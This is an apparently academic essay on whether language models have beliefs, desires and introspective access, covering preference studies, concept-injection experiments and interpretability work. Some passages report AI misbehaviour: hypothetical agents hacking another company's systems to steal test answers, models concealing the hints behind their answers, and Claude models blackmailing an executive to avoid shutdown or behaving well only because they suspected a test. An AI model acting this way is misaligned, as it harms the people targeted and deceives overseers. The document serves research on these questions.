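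Acceptances guide action, have to fit together to some extent and can concern any subject. A state could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions and still be an acceptance rather than a belief. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see whether the state changes, which a probe that labels isolated sentences true or false can't do.

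Friedman and Duede have the same worry about intentions. In earlier work on models that write rhyming couplets, the philosopher Williams found that a model on course to end a line with one word was still influenced by another word that would also have rhymed. He took this to suggest that the model had not committed itself as people do when they intend something. They reply that people often keep a second plan in mind and choose a first one that leaves it open. Looking at the two words alone won't show which description is right.

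One proposal is to study a model's behaviour in many contexts first, then use the findings to decide what to look for inside it. On this view, starting with the internals would be like trying to discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A model's context includes its training and standing instructions, the wording of the request, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains. Researchers can vary each of these separately.

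The argument shows that a probe alone can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but it doesn't show that internal methods never could. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to assume that a data file is correct. Researchers could read the agent's activations while it writes a routine summary, while it decides whether to delete the only backup, and when the user asks whether the file is really correct. A reading that changed with the stakes while the evidence stayed the same would suggest acceptance, and one that changed only when the agent found an error in the file would suggest belief. Friedman and Duede accept that somebody might design such an experiment but regard this as a research task in itself. They are right that the design would come from knowing how believers and accepters behave.

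In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret the mechanisms and behaviour of AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. The long-term aim is thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Each entry would have to give the attitude as well as its content, so a log that confused believing a proposition with accepting it would contain errors. Chalmers assesses the weaknesses of several possible tools, including probes and reading a model's written reasoning. He also draws on philosophical theories of interpretation, which look at a state's role in the whole system.

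Friedman and Duede's objection is therefore stronger against anyone who hopes to read attitudes from a single probe than against Chalmers. They do differ from Chalmers about priorities. They think we can answer many practical questions, such as whether to trust a system with a task, from its behaviour without deciding whether it has attitudes. That seems right for a single task, but a record of attitudes would be more useful where the system might face untested situations.

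### Whether models have stable preferences

Desires raise the same difficulties, and most of the evidence comes from asking models to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and made them say which they preferred. They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would show up as indifference. Then they looked for numbers, or utilities, that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, and

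P(choosing *x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. They also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, and in the largest models the probability of such a cycle was below 1 per cent. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they get larger.

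*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, casts doubt on conclusions of this kind. It tests three assumptions behind studies that use surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares: that the results don't depend on the format of the questions, that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it take a particular culture's view. The tests counted against all three. Results changed with how the researchers presented the questions, and small differences in method could change a study's conclusion.

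The two sets of results are compatible, because choices can be coherent within one format and still change in another. Asking each question in both orders removes the effect of order, but the model still has to choose. A model might call two lives equally valuable if it could, but lean slightly towards one answer when it has to print "A" or "B". Its forced choices might be perfectly consistent and yield precise utilities, even though it would never act on the difference when it had another option. People's choices also depend on how they are asked, so some instability doesn't rule out desires. But to predict what a model will do, an interpreter needs to find preferences that hold across formats.

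In a later study, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour when moving around a virtual environment and choosing topics of conversation. The two often agreed, though more in some models and conditions than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers presented the same questions differently.

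All these models are at least a generation old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. A conclusion about method has better support, namely that a preference is a good candidate for a desire when it appears in forced choices, open answers and actions, whereas a ranking from one format is mainly evidence about that format.

### "It only predicts words"

Some critics reject in advance any attribution of beliefs or desires to a language model, on the grounds that it only predicts the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that explaining a model's behavior as next-word prediction rules out beliefs only if that explanation competes with one in terms of beliefs and is better.

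Predicting text and tracking the truth often don't compete. A system might be good at predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" because it has learned arithmetic. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and as a result they track the truth about many things. Shevlin, who also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, makes a similar point in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) using the psychologist David Marr's levels of explanation. We can explain how people sense temperature by what the ability is for, by how the brain compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by which nerves carry the signals, and all three explanations can be true.

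Explaining a model's answer as word prediction is also uninformative. The explanation applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. If we attribute a belief to the model, we can at least predict how it will answer related questions.

The explanations do sometimes compete. For example, if a model claims to feel pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text may fully account for the claim. Both papers accept this and limit their defence mainly to states such as beliefs and desires, which we identify largely by what they lead a subject to do.

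Other critics point to failures that seem to show that models never understood anything. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" and answered that a surgeon must be a boy's mother even when the riddle's wording ruled this out. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the first failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, because the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. They compare the second to the mistake people make when they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, forgetting that it was Noah.

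These explanations are plausible, but a defender could excuse any failure this way, so they are more convincing when they predict something new. If tokens are the problem, a model should count letters much better when spaces separate them, and if it doesn't, that explanation fails. The replies remove a general reason for denying that models have beliefs, but it takes tests like this one to show which beliefs, if any, a particular model has.

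### "It only plays a role"

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we treat a chatbot's apparent attitudes like those of a character in a play. We can predict what an angry character will do without supposing that anyone is angry. This approach works well for some of the stranger model outputs. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The model wrote that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The system had no body, but we can attribute the intention to a character.

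Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires an actor. An angry character sounds angry because a real person intends to portray anger, so the comparison explains the chatbot's behaviour only if something behind the character has intentions of its own. One could reply that no single author is needed. In a Surrealist game, each person added to a picture or a sentence while seeing only part of what was already there, and the result made sense although nobody had planned it. Shevlin thinks the game is a good analogy for models before fine-tuning, which drift from one voice to another, but a weaker one for an assistant that keeps the same aims while it searches the web, takes in new information and works with other agents.

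The objection assumes that only an actor could supply that consistency. Training might instead produce a stable character with no actor behind it. An interpretationist would then have good reason to say that the character itself has the attitudes, provided that attributing them helps predict what the system does. A representationalist would want to know whether the network holds the character's "beliefs" in the same way as other information or marks them as pretence. If probes still classified the monk's statement that the sun goes round the earth as false, that would support the view that the network represents the statement as false even though the character asserts it.

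Shevlin proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely it enters into reasoning. Human beliefs already vary in this way. For example, patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't draw the expected conclusions, such as that the real relative is missing. A model's state might respond well to evidence within a conversation but disappear when the conversation ends. This description is more useful for prediction than deciding whether to call the state a belief.

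### A motive in the records

Suppose a company is testing the hacking ability of 1,000 AI agents running on the same network, and 600 of them break into another company's systems. An investigator might attribute a motive to the agents based on the messages they exchanged and the reasoning each one wrote down.

The agents may have wanted to steal the test answers or to find out how the scoring program worked. Either motive would explain the break-in, so telling them apart requires evidence of behaviour that would differ between them: what the agents told one another they were looking for, what they examined first, and whether they continued after finding something that would have satisfied only one of these aims.

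These records are unusually rich, since an investigator of a human crime rarely has the suspects' reasoning and messages in writing. But the number of agents adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose an agent interested in the scoring program would ask about it 80 per cent of the time, and one interested in the answers would ask about it 20 per cent of the time. One such question then favours the first motive by four to one. If the 600 agents read one another's messages, however, one agent's question may have prompted the rest, so their questions are not 600 independent pieces of evidence.

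It matters here too which subject we attribute the motive to. The other 400 agents did not join in, so a motive that belonged to the network alone would not explain why only some agents attacked. The explanation would also need to mention what each agent had been told or had read. The 600 that attacked need not all have had the same aim.

Which desire we attributed to the agents would matter in practice, even if nobody settled whether they had desires in the full sense. A company that believed the agents wanted the answers might move the answers somewhere safer. But if the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked, they would still have the same reason to break in.

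## Testing what language models report about themselves

An investigator who wanted to know why the 600 agents broke into a company could also ask them. They would probably answer clearly, as language models do when asked almost anything about themselves. But models are trained on countless explanations people have written of their own actions, so they can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches anything that happened inside the network. Developers also train models in what to say about themselves. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, may have learned this description in training without inspecting anything, as Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

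### What a test has to rule out

Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of tokens is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues asked models to write a sentence and then estimate their own temperature. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model shown the same request and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well. The models were judging the style of the sentence, as any reader could, rather than reporting an internal setting.

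Song and colleagues could discover this because they knew the true temperature and had an outside observer for comparison. A good test needs both, as well as a question whose answer isn't in the text.

Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences about everyday actions, each labeled according to the activations it produced in the model. The model learned from these examples to predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like evidence that it could observe its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) then trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent tokens before the network processes them. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version of the test, they made the labels arbitrary, so they no longer matched the sentences' meanings. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored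 by always giving the most common label.

Lindsey adds a stricter condition, that the model must have registered something about its internal state before writing the word that reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write the word it has been pushed towards. The report is correct and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have registered that state before the word appeared. Lindsey concedes that his own experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

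### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had information the records lacked.

Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have worked out its response and then reported some feature of it. The woman could likewise predict which café she would choose by imagining the choice, and still have no idea what made her choose it. Song and colleagues raised another objection, based on their finding that models predict other models better the more similar the two are. Since a model is most similar to itself, they saw no advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity would explain.

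Later tests have mostly gone against the idea that models have special access to themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two small models, Qwen3-8B (April 2025) and Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024), to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. Each model learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. For both models, the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own.

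In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated at only 0.24 with what they did, even when they were given the exact questions in advance. When they were given a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19. For Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), reading the same records as an outsider, it was 0.28. The useful information was in the records, and the models had no advantage in reading their own.

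### Weights the researchers chose

These tests concern what a model will do, but an interpreter also wants to know why. Jan Betley and colleagues took a step towards this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of particular behaviour, such as taking the riskier of two options. Models trained on the risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk in a new conversation, although nothing in that conversation indicated this.

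In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) extended the method to attribute weights. One co-author, Adam Morris, also led the human studies of homes and films. The team invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing a flat, and Thor a refrigerator. They gave each chooser random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

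The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices for the models to consult.

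In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they invented 100 more choosers without teaching the models anything about them, to see whether training in self-report also helped with preferences the models already attributed to such characters.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
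| Random weights and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and reports by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reported, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same for untaught preferences, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same for untaught preferences, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

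The third row shows that the reports could not have come from common sense about flats and refrigerators. The last two rows are more encouraging for anyone who hopes to train models to explain themselves, because they involve preferences the researchers had not planted.

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the correlation of about 0.80 found in people. But the human figure is the average of each person's correlation, whereas each model figure is a single correlation across all the choosers' weights. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one chooser's weights are 10, 20 and 30 and the model reports 40, 50 and 60, while another's are 40, 50 and 60 and the model reports 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is 1 for each chooser but −0.54 for all six weights together.

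The tasks also differed. People reported their own preferences, just after choosing and without training. The models reported on behalf of characters, with fewer attributes and no choices to remember, and did best only after training on the right answers. So we can't use these results to say whether people or models know themselves better.

These results also don't show that the models looked inward. Fine-tuning that taught a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings, so the model could report the preference without consulting it. Plunkett and colleagues accept this and say that they did not test for introspection. One missing comparison is a second model trained on the first model's choices and asked to report how the first weighs each feature. The untuned models had seen no choices, so they were not well-informed observers. But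 if an interpreter only wants to know how a model weighs ceiling height, an accurate report is useful however the model arrived at it.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's experiments come closer to testing for introspection. They use concept injection, which means adding the activity pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state and asking whether it notices. The main experiment proceeds as follows:

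1. The researchers ask the model to tell them about bread, say, and record its activations just before it answers. They subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. They tell the model that they can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so on some trials but not on others.
3. On an injection trial, they multiply the list by a chosen strength and add it to the activations in one layer while the model reads the question and answers.
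4. They ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Another model judges the answer. It counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions bread, and then names the concept correctly.

The order matters because a model will soon start writing about bread if a strong pattern representing bread is added to its activations. It could then infer from its own text that something was wrong, as anyone else reading the text could.

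Lindsey tested Claude models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.1 (August 2025) did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials when he chose the most effective injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the models in public use never reported one.

A positive report is therefore much better evidence than a negative one. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" would then be right at least 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87 per cent, of the time. After a "no", the probability of an injection is still about 44 per cent, only slightly below the 50 per cent before the model answered.

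The success rate also depends on the question. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection. It said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injected concept and 20 per cent of trials without one, but only 2 answers in 50 suggested that it had recognised an injected concept. He warns that other details in the models' answers may be invented even when the detection is real. For instance, some answers described an emotional response to the injection, which the experiment did not test.

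Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. A model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researchers write "bread" as its answer, which has nothing to do with the sentence. When they ask whether it meant to say that, it usually calls the word an accident. If they repeat the trial but add the bread pattern to the activations before the answer, the model more often accepts the word as its own and makes up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern afterwards, while the model reads the question about its answer, doesn't have this effect.

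The model must therefore be using its earlier activations, and not just the text, to decide whether it meant the word. But its explanation of why it thought of bread is a confabulation, since the real reason was the researchers' intervention. The same answer can contain both a report based on an internal state and a confabulated explanation, as the split-brain patient's did.

### Noticing something without knowing what

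Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B (April 2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), and 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen detected up to 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but in no layer did it name the concept correctly more than 14 per cent of the time. (These figures leave out garbled answers.)

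If a model partly recognised an injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, such as "flour" for "bread". But 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts and were otherwise mostly unrelated to them.

Lederman and Mahowald also gave the models a clue by having them say the concept's name where they would normally acknowledge the instructions with "Ok". This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different processes. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance without detecting its content. When a model names the right concept, it is because the injection makes that word more likely. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's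 account of how people explain their own behavior.

Qwen's reports of injected thoughts were not entirely reliable evidence of detection. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it rarely said this about another model, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so some detection remains to be explained, but less than the raw rates suggest.

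### Whether injection just produces a "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a case in which nothing remained. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and looked at the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, not only at the answer it printed. The difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" sets the odds between them:

P(YES) / P(NO) = exp(score for YES − score for NO)

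Without an injection, the score for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the score for "YES", so the probability of "YES" was about 2 per cent. A strong injection in the earliest layer raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19, and its probability to about 32 per cent. This increase is not good evidence that the model detected the injection, because the same injection produced a shift of 3.22 when the question was about a plain fact, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in other small models.

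Lindsey had checked whether injections made his models more likely to say yes in general by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not say yes more often. However, counting answers is not a very sensitive check. If "NO" starts 10 logits ahead of "YES", which is plausible for an obvious falsehood, a shift of 3.22 logits towards "YES" raises its probability from 0.005 to 0.1 per cent. A few hundred trials would probably show no change.

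Hahami and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which a general tendency to say yes would not help. They injected a concept while Llama read one of ten sentences, then asked it to identify the sentence. Llama was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time (chance was 50 per cent). Both abilities disappeared when the concept was injected in a later layer. So even a small model can use information about a disturbance in its activations, though its yes-or-no answers don't show this.

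Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their activations or only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, both are present on the same trials, so a model could pass by detecting either. The researchers added trials with no injection but with a strange instruction telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) and Qwen3-32B (April 2025) both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injected thoughts on the added trials. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

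This is good evidence that the two models were responding to oddness in general, but weaker evidence that they can't introspect at all. A person who suddenly feels strange may not know whether the cause is a drug or something she has just heard, but she is still right that she feels strange. Singh and colleagues grant that a system might monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They object that the results can be explained without such monitoring, since a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. To distinguish monitoring from a simple rule, researchers have to find out how the models produce their reports.

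### How the detector works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process in Gemma 3 27B (March 2025), with Lindsey as one of their advisers. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one kind of thing, and found two groups involved. "Gate" features in later layers are active by default and promote the answer "No". "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers each respond to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they can switch the gates off. When they do, the model reports an injection.

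Macar and colleagues found that changing the gates changed the model's reports. When they left an injection in place but reset the gates to their normal levels, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they set the gates to levels typical of an injection without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25 per cent of trials. Changing the features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made almost no difference.

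This and another result count against explaining detection in Gemma as a mere push towards "Yes". The researchers subtracted one easily detected concept from another, and then the second from the first. In 23 per cent of pairs, both of these opposite patterns led the model to report an injection. If one direction in the activations simply pushed the model towards "Yes", the opposite direction should have pushed it towards "No". The mechanism looks like an anomaly detector, much as Singh and colleagues suspected, though it is more elaborate than a rule about size.

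The ability to detect injections comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the ability appeared when they trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but not when they trained it on good examples alone.

Fine-tuning also seems to hide much of the ability. Training models to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern responsible for refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a small trained adjustment to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. So a model's denial that anything is going on inside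 it may reflect how developers trained it to talk.

Injected concepts don't occur in ordinary use, so it is uncertain how much these results show about everyday self-reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence of a connection. After its models learned to report signals that arose in their own processing, their reports relied on components that also detect anomalies.

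But a model that can detect one kind of state can't necessarily report others. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it from the activations where the answer was forming. With training, the model could name the state without error. Yet simply asking the model, in several ways, produced at most 2.2 percentage points more reports of pain than matched controls did. These results don't show that the model felt anything, but they do show that the absence of a report is poor evidence that a state is absent.

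### Explanations that leave out the real cause

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

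People explain addition by describing how to carry, so the training text is full of such explanations. Carrying is also a correct way to add 36 and 59, so the model's explanation is hard to doubt without examining the network. It resembles the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing a pair of stockings. The tracing method found no sign of carrying, though it relies on a simplified copy of the network and may miss part of the calculation.

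The model gave that explanation after the event. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, which might make those steps more reliable. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

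*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the finding that models used hints in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) about 39 per cent. Miles Turpin and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with older models. When they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer always came first, the models favoured the first option but gave other reasons for choosing it.

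Plunkett and colleagues point out that these studies test whether models mention an influence unprompted, not whether they could report it if asked. Similarly, a student who copied an answer might write out a plausible derivation and admit the copying only when asked. Even so, an interpreter who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it did something has to allow for influences the model never mentions.

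### Which states a model can put into words

A network might be able to report some of its states and not others, and Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the difference in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For every word in a model's vocabulary, their method finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They measure how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer, and average this effect over 1,000 varied texts. The averaging matters because it picks out patterns that generally prepare the model to say a word, and not those that happen to lead to it in one sentence. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for a word is

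score = *u* · (*J* *h*)

where *h* is the list of activations, the table of numbers *J* is the average effect, and *u* is the list that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for that word. The words with the highest scores are roughly the ones that the model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

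*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space but not in the question or the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was reasoning with the pattern as well as reporting it.

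A test with a Spanish passage showed a limit of these self-reports. The researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network still had the information that the text was Spanish and used it to write, even though Claude reported that the text was French.

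According to Anthropic, the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without it, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This may help explain the mistaken account of addition, if the network adds two short numbers without using the J-space. Nobody has shown that it does, and the study of addition used an older model and a different method.

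The method selects these patterns for their effect on what the model says, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. The discovery is that the model also uses them to reason. The sport experiment doesn't meet Lindsey's strictest condition either. Replacing soccer with rugby would change the answer even if the pattern were only the first stage of saying the word and the model didn't separately register the thought. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, so an idea may be present in the network without appearing on the list.

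The J-space can still reveal what a model has not said. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), a newer model than any in Lindsey's experiments, worked as an email assistant. It read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Unlike some earlier Claude models, it never tried to blackmail him. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may have had other effects too, but the result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it took the emails for a test, which nobody could have learned from its behaviour alone.
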